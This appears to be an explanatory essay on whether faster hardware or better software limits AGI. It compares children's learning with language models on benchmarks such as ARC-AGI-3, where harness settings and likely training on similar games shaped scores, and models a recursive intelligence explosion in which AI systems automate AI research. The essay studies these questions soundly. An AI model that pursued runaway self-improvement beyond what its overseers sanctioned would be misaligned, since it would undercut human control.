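People also get better results with more time, and for a while they gained more from it than AI systems did. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a test called RE-Bench in November 2024. It contains seven machine learning research problems, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. METR gave the problems to AI agents, which are models that can write and run programs, and to 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

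With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, but they did best when METR divided their time into many short attempts and kept the best result. The experts seem to have learned something in the first hours that they used later.

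OpenAI found much the same in April 2025, when it asked people and agents to reproduce the results of research papers from scratch. Its model o1 was ahead at first, but people overtook it after about 24 hours.

Newer agents can use many more tokens (words or pieces of words). Early in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated attacks against computer networks. Giving a model 100 million tokens instead of ten million improved results by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. Better models also improved results. With ten million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8.

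The early agents therefore gained little from extra time because of their software, not because of a limit inherent to machines. Later programs could make better use of it. This supports the view that software is the limit, but it also means that fast hardware became more valuable as the software improved.

### A child's share of words

Children have much higher sample efficiency than language models, meaning they need far less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in 2023 that language models receive between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times as many words as a child. Pinker's comparison of 30,000 years with three gives a ratio of ten thousand, at the lower end of this range. The gap has since grown. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

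A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* pointed out that Waymo's driverless cars had driven for millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about fifty times more data through the eyes than the largest language models had received as text. Children may therefore seem efficient only because we don't count what they see. But most of that data tells the child nothing new, because neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical, and blind children also learn to talk.

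A better explanation is that a child doesn't start from nothing. Second Thoughts estimates that evolution has made hundreds of millions of choices about how the brain works, far more than engineers have made about any language model. If so, part of a child's efficiency comes from inherited knowledge, or something like it. That is a reason to doubt that an AGI starting with almost nothing would learn as quickly as a child.

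Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best model on a child-sized amount of text. One category allows 10 million words and another 100 million, roughly what a child hears by age 13. The models have to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and answer questions about meaning. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained with two standard methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing words.

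Entries that used more computation tended to score higher in 2024, even though they all had the same number of words. A model can go over the same text many times, as a child might reread a book. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

Faster hardware can make up for some missing experience, but so far not much. In September 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of text if computing power were unlimited. By repeating the text, enlarging the models and combining several of them, they matched what the usual method would achieve with about five times as much text. This fivefold saving is useful, but small compared with the gap in data between models and children, which is at least ten-thousandfold.

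A child's experience may contain more than these figures suggest. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of six months and two years. The model learned to match many words with the right objects, though this is still far short of talking. It chose the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

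### Children and models on the same tasks

Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and colleagues showed children, adults and AI models an everyday object that changed in colour, size, number or orientation, and asked what the same change would do to a different object. In their 2025 results, the models could often identify what had changed, but children as young as three were better at identifying how it had changed and applying that change to a new object, which the models had trouble doing.

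BabyVision, a test published in January 2026, uses 388 visual problems that require hardly any language. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds, while adults averaged 94.1%. Newer models may well do better, but in early 2026 a system could outperform its examiners on physics questions and still do worse than a child starting school on these visual problems.

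An experiment with a toy detector bears more directly on Popper's theory. The detector lights up when the right objects are placed on it. In some versions any one special object is enough, and in others it takes two together. Gopnik and her colleagues had found that children are better than adults at discovering the two-object rule, perhaps because they are less committed to expecting the one-object rule. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues found that language models had the same difficulty as adults.

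The researchers then had the model list several hypotheses about the machine and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted. Its bias towards the simpler rule shrank considerably, although its weights had not changed. Explicit guessing and criticism improved the model's thinking, and each extra hypothesis required extra computation, so better method and more hardware work together here.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

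The most direct test of learning is to give a system something new and count how much experience it needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small computer games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that people could solve every game.

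The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a system takes, not how long it takes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the number of human actions divided by the number of AI actions, squared. If a person needs ten actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns nothing extra. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a system solved half the games, and OpenAI has estimated that the average human tester would get about 48%.

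When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, later revised to 0.50%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day.

### One model, two scores

The difference between Astra's two scores came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's methods, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and replace a long history with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings for how much the model reasons.

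| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly helped in the Standard harness, although a little was worse than none and the gains shrank at higher levels. In the other harness it hardly mattered. Extra reasoning couldn't make up for what Astra forgot in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort and OpenAI's way of keeping its memory than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

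OpenAI had already found out why with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI describe how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

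When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The low score was therefore largely due to how Sol's reasoning and history had been handled, rather than a near-inability to learn a new game.

Whether such help is fair depends on what it contains. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. On the first game, the people who built the harness had done most of the learning. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejected harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) is stricter. It treats a game with a changed description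 or missing pictures as a different environment, so comparisons between agents should hold these things fixed.

Astra's two scores are good evidence that software matters, because the weights were the same in both cases. But the missing software was a way of keeping notes and memories, which engineers already had and could switch on without a new theory of how minds create explanations. Memory also wasn't the only factor, since Sol had the same kind of help and did far worse, though on a different set of games.

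### Is this learning by guess and criticism?

With OpenAI's memory and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. So a model trained on vastly more data than any child receives can learn a new game from less experience than an adult needs. In this respect it resembles Yudkowsky's educated physicists more than a newborn.

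It was far less efficient in other ways. Astra's maximum-effort run cost more than $17,000, whereas the human players cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses. ARC Prize calculated that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The score is based on the number of actions and not the amount of thinking, so a system can score well by thinking a great deal about each action, which is easier on a faster machine.

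ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs. In the maze with patrols, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for fighting and for the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. From the outside, this looks a lot like guessing and criticism. Researchers can compare it with people's guesses in some detail, because *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides recordings of people thinking aloud as they explore the same kind of game.

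Deutsch could object that the games' designers already knew the rules, but the same objection would apply to a child working out what a word means, and he accepts that the child is forming explanations. A stronger objection would be that Astra didn't choose to play. ARC Prize says that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals, and that it isn't claiming Astra is an AGI.

The models may also have been trained on similar games, since Anthropic and OpenAI finished their recent models after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it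 did worse than the older model. We would expect this pattern if some of the progress came from familiarity with this kind of game.

This weakens the case that Opus 5 learns new things the way a person does, and the same doubt applies to Astra until somebody tests it on very different games. Still, sceptics should be careful about which failures they rely on. In August 2025, Second Thoughts doubted that models could pick up new ideas from a few examples, because the models did badly on the older ARC puzzles. Less than a year later, Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first set of those puzzles and 90.4% on the second.

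### Learning that lasts

A child who learns a game on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, but Astra retains what it learned only if somebody saves the record. Its memory during a game is part of the conversation, and its weights don't change as it plays. An ordinary model could run for a thousand years in separate conversations and start the last one with no more knowledge than it had in the first. This is probably the biggest difference between a model in use and a child, and faster hardware would not remove it.

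Second Thoughts compares current models to new employees on their first day, who don't know where anything is or whom to ask. Models do everything "in their first hour on the job". A long enough conversation might substitute for learning, but long conversations are expensive, and models don't manage their memories as fluently as people do.

The simplest remedy is to let a model keep notes between conversations. The software company Agno had models write down what they learned from playing ARC-AGI-3's public games and read the notes when they played again. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% this way. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that a smaller and cheaper model, Gemini Flash, scored 37.33% without notes and 96.42% with notes written by another model, while producing only a third as much text.

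Agno sells software for building agents. The models were replaying games they had notes on, so this isn't evidence that they could solve new ones. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* does at least record every action and submit finished games for official scoring. The experiment shows how easily one model can pass on what it has learned to another. A critical rationalist needn't call this uploading, because the second model still had to read the notes and apply them. It is more like giving a pupil a very good textbook, though the model reads its notes in seconds.

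Changing the weights would be closer to how a child learns, but it tends to damage what a network has already learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it soon lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid it in large models mainly by mixing all kinds of material in one long training run, which isn't possible if the lessons arrive one after another.

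In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a way to teach a model new skills with less loss of earlier ones. They have the model answer with a worked example in view, then train the same model to answer similarly without it. Because the model is learning from answers in its own style, its weights need to change less. In their tests, one model acquired several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. These laboratory tests covered far fewer skills than a person learns over a working life, but today's products lack this sort of learning.

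Also in January 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues let a model keep training while it worked on a single hard problem. It made many attempts, and the better ones changed its weights before it tried again. It improved on the best known results for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote some graphics-chip code that ran up to twice as fast as earlier versions. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. Here faster hardware directly meant faster learning. But a computer could score every attempt immediately, and the researchers wanted the best solution to one problem rather than a model that would remember it for the next.

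Most work isn't scored instantly. Second Thoughts estimates that a model learns roughly one bit from each practice task if the only feedback is whether it succeeded. Turing saw this weakness in teaching by reward, and it gets worse as tasks get longer, because a model practising month-long projects would learn about one bit a month. Faster hardware would speed this up only for projects that can be done entirely inside a computer.

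Developers could instead send thousands of copies out to work and combine what they learn, which might make up for each copy learning slowly. But working as an accountant would change a copy's weights differently from working as a therapist, and Second Thoughts doubts that anyone can simply merge the two copies. The accounting copy would also have learned its clients' secrets, which the combined model would have to forget.

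## Could a faster AGI remove the software limit itself?

Someone can accept that software is the limit and still expect a fast AGI to far surpass people. Computers keep improving while the program is missing, so the later it is discovered, the better the first AGI's hardware will be. An AGI could also write software, and its speed would then help overcome the software limit.

### The longer the wait, the bigger the overhang

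A hardware overhang grows with every year that nobody finds the program. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year. If that rate lasted five years, a program discovered in 2031 instead of 2026 would have almost 400 times as much computing power to run on. Its owners could run almost 400 times as many AGIs. They might also run each one faster, if the program's work divided up well among many chips. This growth rate may not last, because it needs enormous amounts of money and electricity.

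This is most awkward for people who are sure that hardware isn't the obstacle. If one missing philosophical idea is holding up AGI, as Deutsch suspects, chips will accumulate until somebody has it. If AGI instead needs bigger machines, as Moravec thought, somebody will probably build it soon after machines become just powerful enough to run it, and the first AGI may be slow and very expensive.

Even then there could be a kind of overhang, because developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run one copy of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do AI research as well as experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that a single leading developer's present computers could run enough of these systems to match at least millions of top researchers, compared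 with the thousands that such companies now employ.

Even with an overhang, the first AGI would still need an education, but there would be room to run many copies of it once it had grown up. The first version of the program might waste most of the computing power it used, so that an overhang that seemed large would be small in practice. But an AGI that could write software could start removing that waste.

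### Doublings that come sooner or later

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Suppose that 1,000 AGIs, each as good at research as a human, run on a fixed number of chips and all work on reducing the computing power their program needs. When they halve it, the same chips can run 2,000 AGIs. The larger group can do more research towards the next halving, but the easiest improvements have already been made.

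Economists describe the balance with a number r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose the program has already taken 1,000 researcher-years of work. If r is 1, doubling its efficiency takes another 1,000 researcher-years, which the 1,000 AGIs supply in one year. The next doubling takes 2,000 researcher-years, but there are now 2,000 AGIs, so it also takes one year.

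If r is 2, total effort has to grow by about 41% for efficiency to double, so the AGIs finish the first doubling in five months. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple, which takes them three years. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get faster if r is greater than 1. For simplicity, the table assumes that the number of AGIs rises only when a doubling is complete.

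| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years | 1,536 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 9.4 months | 8.4 months | 7.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 | 5.0 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 1 week |

Taken literally, the last row would give infinitely many doublings in about 17 months. That can't happen, because every program needs some computing power to run. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study by Davidson and Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, therefore also models how far software is from its limits. It includes the initial speed-up from automating AI research and an allowance for the waste when many researchers work in parallel.

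Davidson and Houlden's study builds on one from earlier in 2025, in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI systems did all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of r. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers estimated 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from image recognition and 1.89 from language models.

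Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But most of the published ranges for r include values below 1, at which the acceleration would die out. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research and had more computing power every year, whereas the AGIs in the example have only the chips they start with.

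### Thinking without more experiments

Deutsch argues that an AGI improving its hardware would have to wait for experiments. The same applies to improving its software, because AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computers. If the number of chips is fixed, an AGI that thinks a thousand times faster may have a thousand times as many ideas to test but no more computers to test them on.

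How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, every unit of research needs a fixed amount of each, and extra thinking is useless without extra computing power. The higher σ is, the more a researcher can make up for a shortage of one with plenty of the other. If computing power C and thinking labour L have equal weights, research output is

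(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose both start at 1, so output is 1, and only L increases. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(½ + ½/L). This is Amdahl's law again, with a waiting share of one half, and output can't exceed 2 however large L becomes. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −¼. As L grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches (½)^(−4), which is 16.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited thinking |
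|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, fixed computing power limits how fast research can go, so extra thinking alone can't sustain the feedback. But the limit may be high. It is 16 times the normal rate if σ is 0.8 and 512 times if σ is 0.9, so a small error in σ changes it greatly. Even at 16 times the normal rate, researchers would do a year's work in 23 days, at least until good ideas became harder to find.

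Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to an AI that can perfectly replace a human researcher. If σ is above 1, progress explodes whenever the returns to research are high enough, much as in the example of the 1,000 AGIs. If σ is below 1, it explodes only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have caused an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

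They then tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a firm will use much more computing power per employee if it can easily replace people with computers, and hardly any more if it can't. The size of this increase, compared with the change in relative prices, gives an estimate of σ.

The first estimate was 2.58, which means that thinking and computing power replace each other easily. The estimate was −0.10 under the assumption that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current training runs. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

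Both results come from the same history, in which computing became much cheaper and firms spent a growing share of their money on it. If firms were buying computing power, they were switching to something that had become cheaper. If they were buying experiments at the largest scale, each one had become more expensive because training runs had grown so much, and firms spent more because they had no substitute.

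The data are too limited to show which is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to guess some wages from job advertisements, and they assumed that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed the same, but they warn that their estimates could be badly wrong if it changed.

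How much the bottleneck limits progress depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at full size. A researcher who can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. A good explanation of why a method works should help researchers predict when a small result will hold at full size. An AGI that was good at finding such explanations might therefore gradually ease the bottleneck, which a fixed σ doesn't allow for.

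The shortage of experiments is an awkward defence of the software limit, because if an AGI couldn't improve its software for lack of chips to test its ideas on, the limit would be hardware. Deutsch considers the missing idea a matter of philosophy, which doesn't require data centres. If further improvements to an AGI's program also depended on philosophy, extra thinking would help a great deal and the feedback would be stronger.

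### Work that AI can't yet do

These models assume an AI that can do everything a researcher does. Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity of labour, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Expecting Vinge's fast dog to reach human insights would be a more extreme case of the same mistake.

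In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, the computing power AI needs for the tasks it can already do and the share of tasks that only people can do must both fall fast enough. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would limit progress. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient would spread the same computing power over more and more work.

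People would slow research less than one might expect, because they could all move to the tasks the AI didn't do. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, an AI that did 90% of the work at no cost would allow about 370 times as much research as people could do alone. An AI that did 26% would allow at most about 2.2 times as much.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for reducing the work that only humans can do and 1.07 for making AI cheaper to run, where each has to exceed 1. When he varied his assumptions 200,000 times within the range of the published evidence, progress accelerated in 49% of cases, which he says is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which he regards as one of the biggest possible obstacles. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which AI is becoming cheaper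 to run, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

If Deutsch is right that today's systems can't create explanations, there may be some research they will never do, which would stop the feedback however cheap they became. An AGI in his sense would remove that obstacle, because it could learn any task a person can. So his theory gives a reason to doubt that language models will cause an explosion, but it also implies that an explosion would be easier once there is an AGI.

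### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems already do much of the routine work of building their successors. Anthropic reports that AI systems write more than 80% of its approved code. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year.

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic got the figure by dividing its work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by the staff time spent on each, and rating how far AI had taken them over. It used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them. Under Tadepalli's formula, even if none of this work had needed people, the amount of research could have reached at most about 2.2 times the normal level. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic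 reported finding no sustained two-fold acceleration.

Some evidence suggests that the systems can help with more than routine work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic compared AI models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Its model Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than the researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that produced its own idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop. But they also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

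Estimates of how much faster people work with AI vary widely and mostly come from the workers themselves. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. Lines of code approved per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the middle of 2026, but that doesn't mean progress rose eightfold.

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to check whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI methods raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also assumed that r is 1, which means progress slows unless research productivity doubles each time efficiency does. A rise of 4.5 points would therefore have to double research productivity, an increase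 of roughly 15% per point.

To estimate the actual gain, they used the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If research at Anthropic became four times as productive over that period, productivity rose about 9% per point. Each doubling of efficiency then made research less than 50% more productive, short of the 100% needed. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

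This is the best available answer, but it is fragile. If r were 1.9, as one estimate for language models suggests, a gain of about 8% a point would be enough, so 9% would just pass. An average over 16 points could also hide a much larger gain from the latest models. But much past progress came from methods that work better only in larger training runs, so with a fixed number of chips the same research might achieve less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could be too pessimistic, because researchers had little incentive to look for other kinds of improvement while their machines kept growing.

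An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems do best on tasks where they can check the result quickly, such as making code run faster. Some of these gains soon run out. If a program already uses 50% of its chips' capacity, that figure can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at such work but much more slowly at harder things, such as choosing a promising direction for research.

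Deutsch could accept such an acceleration without changing his mind about AGI. But useful tools earn money, and their makers spend much of it on more chips. So even if language models never come close to AGI, they could add to the overhang of computing power available to the first AGI.

### Better ideas, sooner

Critical rationalists reply that a mind improves its thinking by finding better ideas. According to *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, no AI can improve itself to the point of having more potential for creating knowledge than people. It can become smarter only the way people do, by learning, especially by learning good philosophy.

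Progress could still explode even if all of this is true. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the AI only has to be a perfect replacement for a human researcher. The explosion comes from rapid growth in the number of these researchers, none of whom has to have an idea that a person couldn't. The reply concerns which ideas a mind can reach, whereas r and σ concern how soon it reaches them. Similarly, a thousand mathematicians have no more potential than one who could live for ever, but we would expect them to prove a given theorem much sooner.

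The post even describes a feedback loop of its own, in which minds become smarter by acquiring knowledge about how to become smarter. An AGI that discovered a better way of finding its mistakes could use it to look for a still better one. Whether each improvement came sooner than the last would depend on how quickly improvements became harder to find, which r is supposed to measure.

The reply is stronger as a reason to expect a low r. If a million copies of an AGI share a mistaken assumption, they may do a million researcher-years of work every year without correcting it. The models' allowance for duplicated effort is based on human researchers, who differ from one another far more than copies would. The estimates of r also come from problems such as chess and image recognition, where researchers could measure every small improvement. Nobody knows what r is for the kind of conceptual discovery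 that Deutsch thinks AGI requires.

Upbringing might slow the feedback too. Chan and colleagues note that training a large model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. For an AGI of Deutsch's kind, the delay would be a childhood. It could keep its knowledge if its program only became more efficient, but a new kind of program might be unable to use the old one's memories and would then have to grow up from the beginning. If each childhood took 72 days, the earlier figure for a fast pupil with a fast teacher, ten such generations would take about two years.
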